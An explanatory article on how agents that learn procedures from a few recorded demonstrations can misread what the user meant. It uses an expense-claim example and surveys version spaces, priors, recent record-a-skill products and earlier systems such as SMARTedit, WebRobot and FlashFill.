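# How agents misread a user's intent when they learn procedures from a few demonstrations

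## What is learned when a user shows an agent a task?

In programming by demonstration, a user creates a program without writing code, by performing a task while a computer system records the actions and generalizes them. For example, someone who files a similar expense claim every month files it once with the recorder running, and the system turns the recording into a procedure it can run the next month on a different invoice. Researchers have built such systems for about four decades. The newest ones rely on web agents, which are language-model systems that operate websites by clicking, typing and reading pages, and on similar agents that operate a whole desktop.

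The system first records a demonstration, which is one performance of the task by the user, and stores it as a trace of the user's actions and the screens or page elements they touched. It then has to generalize by deciding which parts of the trace to repeat exactly and which to work out again on each run. Values that stay as demonstrated are called constants, and those that change between runs are called parameters. Most of the difficulty is in this step, because a trace contains what the user did and very little about why. Finally, the system runs the resulting procedure on inputs that the user never demonstrated.

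Suppose a user opens a supplier portal, clicks the top invoice in the list, saves it as "Acme-March", files it under "Office" and submits a £420 claim. The top invoice is also the newest, the only unpaid one, and from a supplier called Acme. The user may have chosen it for any of these reasons, or just because it was on top. Next month, the file name presumably has to change while "Office" stays the same. The £420 could be the invoice total or a fixed monthly allowance. The agent has to guess what the user meant in each case. A colleague watching the user would probably get most of this right from knowing how offices work.

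### Macros, examples and training data

A macro also starts from a recording, but it replays the recorded clicks and keystrokes exactly. If the user ran a macro of the invoice demonstration in April, it would click the top row whatever that row contained, save a second file as "Acme-March" (perhaps over the first) and claim £420 again. In effect, it treats everything as a constant. This is a crude generalization, but a user who remembers the demonstration can predict what the macro will do. An agent that changes the file name and reads the new amount is far more useful, but much harder to predict from the demonstration alone.

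Programming by example is a related method in which the user gives sample inputs and their desired outputs but does not show the steps. For the invoice, the user would provide the March list and the finished claim, and the system would have to find a procedure that turns the list into the claim. A demonstration carries more information because it includes the pages the user opened and the order of the steps. It also includes more incidental actions, such as scrolling too far, dismissing a pop-up, or opening the wrong menu and backing out, and the system has to work out that these are not part of the task.

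Developers also train models on large sets of demonstrations, often by many different people, to give them a general ability to operate software. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. When a user records one expense claim, the weights don't change. The agent instead keeps what it has learned about that person's way of doing the job in a separate file. Across thousands of recordings of people handling invoices, the newest invoice will often not be the unpaid one, so the data can help distinguish a rule about new invoices from a rule about unpaid ones. A single recording may not distinguish them, because the newest invoice may also be the unpaid one.

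### Two current products

OpenAI and Anthropic both released products of this type in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's is Record & Replay, a feature of the app for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business* (2026), announced it on June 18. Anthropic's is "Record a skill" in Claude Cowork, the part of the Claude app meant for office work. *Forget prompts* (Sood, 2026) reported its release on July 21 under the name "Teach Claude a skill". Anthropic had already added a narrower version, "Record a workflow", to its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, in December 2025 (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026).

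Both products turn the recording into a skill, a saved, readable set of instructions that an agent loads when it performs a particular kind of task. A skill can also hold examples and code, according to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*. In a personal blog post, *Record and Replay*, Vaughan (2026) calls the OpenAI feature "programming by demonstration", a label that fits both products.

OpenAI's guide *Record & Replay* tells users to choose "Record a skill" from the plugins menu, review a suggested prompt, add any helpful context, approve the request to record and then perform the workflow on their Mac. Codex observes the actions and the window content it needs. When the user stops the recording, Codex inspects what it captured and drafts a skill covering when to use it, what inputs the user has to supply, what steps to follow and how to check that the run succeeded. To run the skill, the user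 starts a new thread, asks for it and supplies whatever is different this time, such as the file to upload or the date range for a report.

The word "replay" is a little misleading, because Codex need not repeat the user's steps. It uses the skill as context for the new task and completes the work with whatever tools are available, which may be clicks on the screen, browser actions or a plugin connected directly to another service. If it fetched the invoices through a plugin, for instance, there might be no list on the screen, and an instruction to take the top invoice would then depend on the order the plugin returned them in.

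At launch, Record & Replay ran only on macOS, required OpenAI's Computer Use feature, and was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. It has since become available outside Codex. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* describes using it in ChatGPT Work, another mode of OpenAI's desktop app.

Anthropic's version records more of what the user says. According to Anthropic's help page *How to create custom skills*, current in late November 2026, the user sends Claude a video of the screen along with clicks, typing and, if the microphone is on, voice. Recording stops after about ten minutes, and Claude receives everything up to that point, as if the user had clicked "Done", so a long workflow could reach Claude without its last steps. The feature works only in Cowork in Claude for Mac, on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

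Claude reviews the recording and shows the user a proposal card. The card offers a new skill or, if the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, changes to that skill. Changes to an existing skill need some care, because Claude could rewrite the rule for ordinary months based on a recording of an unusual one. The user can expand the card to read the skill, and then saves or dismisses it. Anthropic keeps a set of screenshots in the task but not the video or audio, so the user's spoken reasons are preserved only to the extent that Claude wrote them into the skill.

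Both companies advise users to supply information that a recording of their actions would lack. OpenAI advises users to state the goal before recording, along with any specific inputs that might vary between uses. After recording, it advises them to refine the skill to call out "hidden preferences that matter", including naming conventions, field defaults and decision points. Anthropic suggests talking during the recording, since narration can explain why the user skips a step or how the user chooses between two options.

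To follow OpenAI's advice in the invoice example, the user would tell Codex beforehand that the invoice and the amount change every month, and add afterwards that the claim is always for the unpaid invoice. This works if the user realizes the second point needs saying. Someone who went to the portal thinking "I need to claim for the unpaid invoice", and then clicked it, may well feel that the demonstration made the rule obvious, even though that preference is hidden from the agent.

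The user can still review the draft. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* describes an "inspectable, editable skill", and Claude's proposal card serves the same purpose. This review is a form of confirmation, a step at which the user inspects and approves what the system has learned or is about to do. Tom's Guide suggests using it to correct misunderstandings and add rules for decisions that weren't clear from watching. Its sample prompts also build approval into the skill itself, so that the agent asks the user to check the amount, category and receipt before submitting an expense, or the guests before sending a calendar invitation, in case two contacts have the same name. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's help page includes a step where the agent asks which of two readings of the recording the user meant, so users have to find the doubtful points themselves.

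Recorded skills can also reach people who never saw the demonstration. Anthropic lets users share them, and Vaughan points out that a skill recorded in Codex on a Mac can go into a team's code repository, where a colleague can run it with Claude Code on Linux. That colleague has only the written instructions, and so would find it hard to notice that "the top invoice" was a misreading.

### Wrong generalization

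The intended procedure is what the user wants done on all relevant inputs, including those the user did not demonstrate. A candidate procedure is any procedure that reproduces the recorded demonstrations. The intended procedure is normally one of the candidates, but there are many others, even for the short invoice recording. A wrong generalization, also called intent misgeneralization, is a learned procedure that reproduces the demonstrations but differs from the intended procedure on other inputs.

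Suppose the user meant the unpaid invoice, but the agent learned to take the top one. Both procedures select the same invoice from the March list. In April, a stationery firm's invoice arrives last and goes to the top of the list, already paid by card, while Acme's new invoice is unpaid in the third row. The agent downloads the stationery invoice, names the file after the right supplier and month, files it under "Office", reads the amount correctly and submits the claim. The portal accepts it, so the user has claimed for the wrong invoice and has not claimed for Acme's.

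The rule "take the top invoice" is consistent with the trace, and the April run would have been correct for a user who wanted the latest invoice regardless of its status. The error is a mismatch between the procedure and this user's intention, so nobody can find it by comparing the skill with the recording.

The agent's own checks may not catch the misreading either, because Codex drafts its instructions for verifying the result from the same recording as the steps. If it inferred that the user wanted the top invoice, it might well check that the claim matches the top invoice, and the April claim would pass. Such a check is good at catching a form that failed to submit, but much less useful against a misreading that the steps and the check share.

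A written skill may also leave open what the agent should do in a new case. "Download the invoice and submit a claim" is a fair summary of what happened in March, but in April the page has several invoices and the agent has to choose one as it goes. The learned procedure is therefore best understood as what the agent would do when working from the skill. The agent can generalize wrongly when it writes the instructions or later, when it fills a gap in them.

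An agent can also misread when to use a procedure. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can load an installed skill automatically when it judges the skill helpful. Claude uses a description of at most 200 characters to decide when a skill applies. One recording shows only one occasion for using the procedure. If the description covers "supplier documents" but the user meant only invoices, the agent might start submitting claims for credit notes.

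Learning the wrong rule is different from failing to carry out the right one. An agent may have learned the right rule, to claim for the unpaid invoice, and then click the row below it, mistype the amount as £402, or give up when the portal logs it out. A wrong generalization would still cause an error if every click landed where the agent aimed it, which is one way to tell it from a misclick. Trying again may well fix a misclick, but an agent that has learned to take the top invoice will take it again. An agent makes a third kind of mistake when it misreads the recording itself, for example by learning to file under "Official" what the user filed under "Office", so that its procedure would not reproduce even the March demonstration.

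The term should also be distinguished from goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues (2022) studied in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to collect a coin that always sat at the far end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Shah and colleagues (2022) gathered further cases, including some outside reinforcement learning. The logic is the same as in the invoice example, but in goal misgeneralization the model learns the wrong goal in training and stores it in its weights. A model that misreads a demonstration can be trying to do just what the user wants while working from a wrong account of what that is, and the user could often correct that account by editing a line of text.

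## Why does one demonstration fit many different procedures?

A system learning from a recording must make many decisions about what the user meant. Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby sorted these decisions into kinds in *Characterizing PBD Systems*, written for *Watch What I Do*, a 1993 book on programming by demonstration (PBD). They compared systems by how each determined which object the user meant, which values would change, and where the procedure should loop or branch. They also listed habits that make people's demonstrations hard to learn from. Most of the systems in the book worked on drawings, text or office files, but the categories fit web agents well.

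### Which object and which value

A data description is the rule a procedure uses to pick out an object, such as "the first row" or "the unpaid invoice". Suppose a user searches for hotels and clicks a result. The agent could describe that hotel by its position (the first result), its label ("Hotel Astoria"), its content (the cheapest with free cancellation) or its relation to something else (the nearest to the venue the user had just looked up). All four descriptions fit the hotel the user clicked, but they could pick out four different hotels in a later search.

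In *SmallStar*, a chapter about the simulated office desktop where he introduced data descriptions, Halbert shows that one demonstration can fit several rules even with only three files. A user sees A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS in a list and deletes the first and last. The rule could be "files ending in .BAS", "files starting with A", or both together. On a system with typed commands, the user might have entered "delete *.BAS", which states the rule. With a mouse, the user searches the list by eye and gives the computer only the selected files. People mostly use websites by pointing, so the rule is also missing from most clicks in a web agent's trace.

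A demonstration can also leave unclear whether the user chose an object for what it is or for where it was. *Programming by Example* (Halbert, 1984) describes a user who prints a document from a folder. The user may want to print that same document every time, or whatever document is in the folder at the time. A web agent faces the same ambiguity when a user demonstrates downloading a PDF from a "Latest figures" page.

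One demonstration may not show whether a typed value is a constant or a parameter. If a user types "14 May" into a booking form, the date could be fixed, or the user could intend to supply a new one on each run. It could also come from an earlier step, such as reading an invitation in another tab, or from a rule such as "the second Thursday of the month". Sometimes only part of a value should change. *A Survey of Demonstrational User Interfaces* (Aoki, 1999) describes a text-editing system, TELS, that generalized the phone numbers 222-3456 and 234-5555 to the pattern 2??-??5?, where each question mark stands for any digit. The pattern fits both examples but would miss most other phone numbers.

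Numbers are especially easy to explain in several ways. Cypher and his co-authors describe a rectangle 40 pixels wide and 120 pixels high, drawn inside a square with 120-pixel sides and near another rectangle of the same width. They list six descriptions of its width, including "40 pixels", "a third of its height" and "the width of the other rectangle". Similarly, the £420 in the expense claim could be 70% of a £600 budget.

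When a demonstration uses the same thing twice, a system also has to decide whether the two uses are linked. SmallStar assumed that they were, and Halbert reports that this worked very well. He gives the exception of a user who means to print two documents on two printers but sends both to one because the other is broken. Similarly, a user might enter the same email address for "contact" and "approver" on a web form because one person happens to be doing both jobs this month.

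### Loops, conditions and stray steps

Suppose a user copies the details of three job applicants from a website into a spreadsheet and then stops. The user might want the agent to copy three applicants, copy everyone on the page, or keep copying until it reaches an application from last week. These match three types of loop that Cypher and colleagues distinguish: repeating a fixed number of times, going through every member of a set, and repeating until a condition holds. It can also be unclear where the loop starts. If the user sorted the list before copying the first applicant, the agent has to decide whether to sort once or before copying each applicant.

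A condition is harder to see, because a single run usually follows only one branch. If the user's company requires a manager's approval for claims of £500 or more, a £420 claim goes through without it. The recording doesn't show that there is a limit, what it is, or what to do with larger claims. Halbert's example is a mailroom that sends parcels under one pound by first-class mail and everything else by fourth-class. A recording of one light parcel would show only that the user chose first class.

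Sometimes a demonstration lacks a step because the user had no need to perform it. Cypher and colleagues describe someone who wants text in bold italics but presses only the italic button, because the sample text is already bold. Websites often remember settings, so this could easily happen to a web agent. If the supplier portal still has its "unpaid only" filter on from the last visit, the user sees only unpaid invoices and clicks the top one. The agent learns to click the top row, and the procedure works until the filter resets.

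Stray steps can be hard to recognize because a mistake can leave the same clicks in the trace as a deliberate step. If a user opens one invoice, goes back and opens another, the first may have been a slip, or the user may have been checking that the two weren't duplicates. OpenAI advises users of Record & Replay to stop recording when the workflow is complete, before any unrelated cleanup, which removes one source of stray steps.

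A trace also puts every step in some order, whether or not the order matters. A user can usually enter a claim's date and amount in either order. But if marking an invoice as processed removes it from the list, the user has to download it first. Cypher and colleagues point out that people vary the order when it makes no difference, but a single recording has no variation to learn from.

Finally, the reason for an action may never appear on the screen. A user booking a flight may skip the cheapest one because that airline lost her luggage last year. McDaniel, in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, describes such reasons as variables inside the user's head. He adds that users often don't realize these variables exist, or assume that their values are obvious. Reasons for avoiding something are particularly hard to demonstrate. Cypher and colleagues give the example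 of choosing an object because it is not red, when the user can only click an object of some other color.

### Thirty-two procedures for one invoice

These ambiguities multiply. In the March recording, the click on the invoice could select the top one, the newest one, the unpaid one or the one from Acme. The file name "Acme-March" is either literal text or a pattern made of the supplier and the month. The category "Office" is either fixed or something to look up for each supplier. The user either always submits the claim or submits it only if it is under £500. Any reading of one decision can go with any reading of the others, so 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 procedures reproduce the recording exactly.

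The count of 32 procedures is conservative. It doubles to 64 if the £420 could be either the invoice total or a fixed allowance. The submission limit could also be any amount above £420. If the agent can combine descriptions, as in "the newest unpaid invoice from Acme", the four properties of the row give 15 descriptions instead of four, and the original 32 procedures become 120.

Many of these procedures will also agree on the next case. Suppose the user meant the agent to claim for the unpaid invoice, name the file by supplier and month, always choose the category "Office" and always submit the claim. In April, the stationery firm's paid invoice tops the list. If Acme's unpaid bill is under £500 and its usual category is "Office", eight of the 32 procedures produce the right claim. Seven of those eight are wrong generalizations. One of them will fail when a different supplier's invoice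 is unpaid, and another when a bill comes to £600. A correct run in April is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned the right procedure.

The multiplication also means an agent can be good at each decision and still often get the procedure wrong. If it got each of the four decisions right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right about 66% of the time.

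### Version spaces and priors

The 32 procedures form a version space, which is the set of all candidate procedures, within a given language of procedures, that fit the demonstrations so far. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, introduced the idea for programs that learn rules from examples, and tested it on a program that learned rules about chemical spectra. His method keeps every rule that fits the examples and eliminates those that conflict with a new one. (Later systems avoided listing the candidates one by one by using a version space algebra.)

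A version space contains only procedures that can be expressed in the agent's language. If those procedures can refer to an invoice's position, date and supplier but not to its payment status, the version space contains no procedure for claiming the unpaid invoice. The agent can still find procedures that reproduce the March recording, but not the one the user intended.

Everything in the version space fits the recording, so choosing among its members requires some other preference. A prior is the preference a system has among candidate procedures before it sees the demonstration. Bayes' rule shows how a prior combines with the evidence:

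P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) P(h)

Here h is a candidate procedure and d is the recorded demonstration. P(h) is the prior probability that the user wants h. P(d | h), the likelihood, is the probability that a user who wanted h would have produced that recording. Their product, scaled so that the results for all candidates add up to one, is P(h | d), the probability that the user wants h given the recording. For two candidates, the rule becomes:

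P(h₁ | d) / P(h₂ | d) = [P(d | h₁) / P(d | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

If both candidates predict the recording equally well, the first ratio on the right equals one, and which candidate ranks higher depends only on the prior.

Suppose that before the recording the agent gives "unpaid" a probability of 0.32, "newest" 0.24, "from Acme" 0.16, "top" 0.08 and "oldest" 0.20. The user clicks the newest invoice, which rules out "oldest". The remaining probabilities rise to 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, but their ratios stay the same. The agent's best choice is "unpaid", which by its own estimate has a 60% chance of being wrong.

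One candidate procedure can make a recording more likely than another does. If the page lists eight invoices, a user who wanted any invoice and picked at random would click the top one only one time in eight, while a user who wanted the top one would click it every time. The recording would favor "top" over "any" by eight to one. But people who would accept any invoice probably click the top one fairly often, so the evidence for "top" would be weaker than that.

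A system needs preferences among procedures to generalize from a demonstration. Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that a learner that considers every possible rule, and requires only that a rule fit the examples, can never go beyond the examples. Suppose an agent considers every possible way of assigning one row to each page it might see. The March recording fixes the row for the March page. If the April page has five rows, each remaining candidate that picks the first row has four counterparts that pick the other rows and are otherwise identical, so exactly a fifth of the remaining candidates pick each row. To prefer one row, the agent needs a reason other than consistency with the recording. Mitchell calls such a reason a bias, which in this sense is a requirement for learning rather than a defect.

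In the glossary of *Watch What I Do*, Myers, Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bias. A feature bias limits which properties a rule can mention, for example allowing position but not payment status. A syntactic bias limits how a rule can combine them, for example allowing "and" but not "or". A preference-ordering bias ranks the remaining rules, and a Bayesian prior is a numerical version of it. Myers, Smith and colleagues also warn that always choosing the most specific rule is useless, because that rule is a list of the examples already seen. For the expense claim, it would be "claim for this invoice, in March".

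A more capable learner would have better biases, but it couldn't recover information that isn't in the recording. Suppose Ana always claims for the unpaid invoice and Ben always claims for the newest. In March these are the same invoice, so their recordings are identical, and an agent that has only the recordings must treat both users alike. In April the invoices differ, so whichever rule the agent chooses, it gets one user's claim wrong. Choosing at random doesn't help, because any increase in Ana's chance of a correct claim reduces Ben's. If nine users in ten are like Ana, the agent can be right 90% of the time by always choosing the unpaid invoice, but reasoning about the recording can't raise that figure.

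A better learner could still help when different procedures leave different traces. Ana might have sorted the list by payment status before clicking, and a weak system could have missed that. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), which presents an agent that learns from screen recordings, argues that people's interactions contain rich information about their intentions if a system can capture and interpret them. That is plausible if Ana sorts the list, but not if she only glances at the status column before clicking, because the recording wouldn't show the glance.

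### How much does world knowledge settle?

A modern language model can arguably rule out most of the 32 procedures as implausible. *ALLOY* (2025), a system that builds web workflows from demonstrations, takes this view, describing language models as able to infer goals, constraints and intentions from what users do. In Bayesian terms, a language model provides a much better prior than the hand-written rules of the 1990s did.

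World knowledge does help with much of the invoice example. Hardly anyone wants to save April's invoice as "Acme-March" or chooses which bill to claim for by its place on the screen. If the model discounts those two readings, 3 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 12 plausible procedures remain. World knowledge helps less with these, because sensible people differ on them. Only some companies have a £500 limit, and users may file everything under "Office" or use a category for each supplier. Even if a model has learned how common each practice is, that doesn't establish which one this user follows.

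*Work2Skill* (2026), which also turns recordings into skills, similarly notes that the request "submit my reimbursement" doesn't specify which internal portal to use, which receipts to attach or what to check before submitting. A recording would show the portal and the receipts, but it might not show the checks if the user made them by eye.

A strong prior can hurt users with unusual habits, who may have recorded a demonstration precisely because the usual way is wrong for them. *Instruction Agent* (2025) follows the demonstrated steps strictly to avoid what it describes as a bias toward "common" approaches. This preserves an unusual sequence of steps, but it doesn't determine which values in the sequence should change.

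A model can also tailor its prior to the user. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) has a language model reason about how a particular user would trade off features of a choice, such as price and quality, and converts the answer into a prior. The model can consider the user's demographics, which seems a sensible starting point when nothing else is known. But if Ana and Ben have the same job, age and income, the method has no basis for telling them apart.

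Information about the user's own past is more useful. Cypher and colleagues suggested in 1993 that a mail system could benefit from a record that its user always files messages from Jean Miller in the Miller folder, though none of the systems they described stored such facts for later use. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven current agents a simulated iPhone, a log of 3,051 past events in one fictional user's life, and 130 requests that left out details. The agents could infer some of these details from the log, such as the user's usual restaurant, but could learn others only by asking, such as the party size for tomorrow's booking.

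The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but only 47.7% of the tasks, because it often got the user's details wrong. It was right on 76.3% of the details it could infer and 51.3% of those it had to ask about. Showing a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the 50 most relevant past events raised its score on inferable details from 35% to 63%, but its score on details it had to ask about barely changed. The agents were given spoken-style requests rather than recordings, and a party size is more like a parameter than a hidden rule, but the result still fits the argument about Ana and Ben. A log of Ana's past claims could well include a month when the newest invoice wasn't the unpaid one, which would settle the question, but without such a month, a longer log of the same kind won't help.

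Language models also tend to fill such gaps without saying so. In the failed runs that Ning and colleagues examined, some agents noticed a missing detail and guessed, while others never treated it as a decision. One agent, asked to book a round trip with no dates, left the dates the app had filled in. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) found something similar in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. The ranking didn't determine the answer, but the models almost always chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even against a bundle of 20 items, and rarely said that this was an assumption.

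Such default preferences can be hard to shift. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports an early experiment in which GPT-3 models saw labeled texts where two features, such as sentiment and punctuation, predicted the labels equally well. The models strongly preferred to label by sentiment, which is usually what a person would mean. Instructions often moved them toward the other feature, but not reliably when the original preference was strong.

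*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) gave Qwen3-30B a list of tools, with percentages showing how much a particular user preferred each one, and had it choose a tool for each query. The model did not choose the user's favorite tool on 61% to 87% of ordinary queries, depending on how the prompt presented the percentages and how strongly it worded the instruction to follow them. The model was right 41% to 46% of the time when it chose the favorite, and 12% to 17% of the time when it didn't.

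## How did earlier systems choose among the possible generalizations?

Before language models, a system's designers had to supply its common sense. They decided which procedures it could choose from, what rules it would use to rank them, and how much of the choice to leave to the user.

### Keeping every candidate

Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, describe SMARTedit, a text editor that learns repetitive edits by keeping every candidate procedure and weighing the candidates. In their main example, a user wants to delete all the comments from a web page's source code. Comments are notes that browsers don't display, and each one begins with `<!--`. The user moves the cursor to the first comment, deletes it and stops recording. SMARTedit compares the document before and after each action and ignores the individual keystrokes, so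 moving the cursor too far and back, or correcting a typo, doesn't affect the procedure.

The cursor movement alone could mean many things. The user may have meant to go to row 4, column 21, or to move 42 characters forward. She may have been looking for the `<!--`, or for the end of "sample" or even "ample", which happened to come right before the first comment.

SMARTedit builds its version space from smaller ones, using what Lau and colleagues call a version space algebra. A union pools alternatives, such as absolute rows ("row 5") and relative rows ("the next row"). A join combines rules that apply together, so joining the row rules to the column rules gives rules like "the fifth column of the next row". A transform converts one kind of rule into another, so SMARTedit can use the same set of positions both for moving the cursor and for choosing where to stop deleting. A whole program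 is a join of the rules for its first action, its second action and so on.

If the choices are independent, SMARTedit can store the small sets separately and combine them only when it needs to. For the expense claim, it would store 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 readings instead of 32 procedures. The saving grows quickly with the length of the task. For 20 steps with ten readings each, 200 stored readings would represent 10²⁰ procedures.

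After each demonstration, SMARTedit removes the rules that conflict with it. To choose its next action, it runs the remaining candidates on the current document and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same result:

P(o) = Σ P(f), summed over every f for which f(i) = o

Here i is the current document, o is a possible result, and P(f) is the probability of candidate f, which depends on weights set by the designers. Each candidate counts toward the result it produces, and more probable candidates count for more.

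In the comment example, the first result of the vote was wrong. SMARTedit put the cursor after the word "example" in the next paragraph, with a probability of 36%, because "example" also ends in "ample". The designers had given text searches more weight than rows and columns, and had given the most weight to five-character search strings, which favored "ample" over the four-character `<!--`. The user asked for another guess and got the right one, at 26%. Accepting it ruled out "sample", "ample" and the row and column rules, and SMARTedit then found the third comment with a probability of 93%. In *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues), which uses a different text, the first guess was right, at 40%.

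A weighted vote among the candidate rules can be more reliable than any single rule. After the March recording in the previous section, the agent gave "unpaid" a probability of 0.40, "newest" 0.30, "from Acme" 0.20 and "top" 0.10. Suppose that in April, Acme's March invoice has left the list and its current one is unpaid, while the stationery firm's paid invoice is the newest and is at the top. "Unpaid" and "from Acme" both select Acme's invoice, which wins by 0.60 to 0.40 even though no rule has a probability above 0.40. If the user accepts that choice, the agent rules out "newest" and "top". The probability of "unpaid" rises to two-thirds and that of "from Acme" to one-third, and the agent still has to choose between them when another supplier sends a bill.

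Lau and colleagues tested SMARTedit on 30 editing tasks, with one of the researchers giving the demonstrations. For 18 of the tasks, it got all the remaining repetitions right after one or two demonstrations. But a task that reformatted an array of numbers took 19 demonstrations, even though SMARTedit handled repetitions 3 through 18 correctly after the first two. The nineteenth repetition crossed the end of a row, where two rules that had always agreed gave different results, and the wrong rule had the higher probability. If that case had come up early, three demonstrations would have been enough.

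The paper also gives a standard bound on how many examples a learner needs if it is to be confident of its rule:

m > (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of procedures the system can express, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For a language of only 32 procedures, achieving an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence takes 65 randomly chosen examples, or more than five years of monthly expense claims. Most tasks need far fewer than this worst-case figure, but a user who gives one demonstration still relies heavily on the designers' weights.

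Six computer science students also tried SMARTedit on seven tasks. Two gave up on the fifth task, but otherwise all six students finished the first six. The seventh needed a loop inside a loop. Only one student completed it that way, and another avoided the nested loop by going through the data twice. The rest had assumed that SMARTedit would learn when to leave the inner loop, but the user had to tell it each time.

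### Guessing a loop and testing it

The students used a version of SMARTedit in which they pressed a button before and after each repetition. Lau and colleagues also tried an interface where the user marks only the start of the recording. SMARTedit then has to keep candidates for every possible loop length, since five recorded actions could be one round of a five-step loop, or one full round of a three-step loop and part of the next.

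WebRobot, a tool for automating work in a web browser, guesses where the loops are and then tests its guesses. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *WebRobot*, illustrate this with a user who has a list of zip codes and wants the address and phone number of every Subway store near each one. The user begins by hand:

1. Enter the first zip code.
2. Click the search button.
3. Copy the address of store 1.
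4. Copy the phone number of store 1.
5. Copy the address of store 2.
6. Copy the phone number of store 2.

WebRobot compares pairs of steps and finds that steps 3 and 5 are the same apart from the store's position on the page. It treats them as part of the first and second rounds of a possible loop over stores, with step 4 completing the first round. It tests this loop by simulating it on saved copies of the pages from the demonstration, because a wrong loop run on the live site might click a button that deletes something. WebRobot keeps a loop only if it reproduces recorded steps beyond the first round. This one reproduces steps 5 and 6, and its next step would be to copy the address of store 3. WebRobot shows the user that step to accept or reject, and after a few correct predictions it continues without asking.

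The loop ends at the bottom of the first page of results. After the user clicks "next page" and copies two more stores, WebRobot finds a program with two loops, one after the other. This program fits all 27 steps so far, but it generalizes wrongly, because it would stop again at the end of the second page. When the user clicks "next page" a second time, at step 44, WebRobot finds a loop over pages with the loop over stores inside it. After the user searches for the second zip code, WebRobot puts a loop over zip codes around both loops.

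WebRobot also has to choose data descriptions. It records each page element by its full path through the page, roughly "the fourth box inside the second box inside the first result". That path may not work for every store, so WebRobot tries alternatives, such as an element's label in the page's code ("locatorPhone" for the phone numbers). It found the intended program for 69 of 76 test tasks with these alternatives, but for only 38 without them. When several programs fit, it looks for the smallest.

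Dong and colleagues took the 76 tasks from a forum for users of iMacros, a commercial browser recorder, and wrote a correct program for each. They fed WebRobot the program's actions one at a time, up to a limit of 500, and checked whether it predicted the next one. On 68% of the tasks, WebRobot got at least 95% of the predictions right, making each in at most half a second. When the researchers used the complete tool themselves, they automated 76% of the tasks, typically after demonstrating about ten actions. Eight students with an average of four years of programming experience automated all five of their tasks, although some made mistakes and needed help to restart.

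All 76 tasks involved copying data from web pages, which often have a regular layout, so the results may not carry over to less repetitive work. WebRobot could also score well without learning the right procedure. On a job-search site, it predicted 88% of the actions correctly with a program that handled the recorded pages one after another. The site had numbered pages and a "next 10 pages" button, and WebRobot's language couldn't describe that kind of paging.

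WebRobot found more than one program for 59 of the 76 tasks, and as many as 101 for one task. The programs predicted different next actions in only 21 of those 59 tasks. In the other 38, a user who checked every prediction would never have had to choose between programs. That is fine if the user needs the data once, but the programs could still produce different results if run again on next month's pages.

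Rousillon, which Chasins, Mueller and Bodik published in 2018, can infer a loop from a demonstration with no repetition. The user collects only the first row of the data she wants. Rousillon then searches each page for a set of similar elements, such as the rows of a table or a list of search results, whose first member includes the elements she used, and writes a loop over the whole set. If she opened the first author in a list and copied the title of that author's first paper, she would get a loop over authors with a loop over papers inside it. The user can read and edit the program, which is written in the Helena language. However, Dong and colleagues report that wrong Helena programs weren't always easy to correct.

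Rousillon saves the user work by assuming that someone who uses one item in a list wants them all. This is usually true when the user is collecting data, but it would be wrong for the expense claim, where the user wants only one invoice from the list. WebRobot's method wouldn't make that mistake from a single claim, but only because it generalizes by finding loops, and the claim contains no repeated steps.

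### Ranking in a mass-market product

Microsoft brought this research to a mass audience with FlashFill, a feature of Excel 2013. The user types the result she wants for a row or two, and Excel fills in the rest of the column. Because FlashFill uses programming by example, it has no trace of the user's steps to interpret.

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method behind FlashFill. The method stores the programs that fit the examples in a compact shared form, much as version space algebra does, and then ranks them. Simple programs, such as those that join fewer pieces of text, rank higher, and so do programs that copy text from the input instead of inserting a constant. For example, if the input is "Ann Lee" and the user types "A. Lee", the "A" could be a constant or the first letter of the name. FlashFill ranks the first-letter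 program higher, so "Bob Ray" becomes "B. Ray" rather than "A. Ray".

The preference for copying is sensible, but it can mislead. Suppose an invoice is for "Office chairs" and the user types the category "Office". Copying the first word fits the example as well as the constant does, and the ranking prefers it, so an invoice for "Printer paper" would go under "Printer". At least the user can see this at once in the filled column, which is probably one reason why a ranking that sometimes fails was good enough for a mass product. (FlashProg, a later research tool, added ways for users to choose among the programs.)

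### Leaving more to the user

CoScripter, developed at IBM, avoids much of the problem by inferring very little. It records a user's actions on the web as a bulleted list of steps in plain English (Lau, 2008, *Why PBD Systems Fail*). For example, someone who searches a property site gets a script that repeats that search, and can change the search by editing the text. The steps have no formal syntax, so when the script runs, a parser uses rules of thumb to interpret each one on the current page. Today's skills resemble CoScripter scripts in form, although a language model now writes and interprets them.

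For the expense claim, a script of this kind would probably name the invoice the user clicked. The user would have to change that name each month or replace it with a more general description. Users of Halbert's SmallStar in the 1980s also had to edit the recorded program if they wanted a more general description, a loop or a condition.

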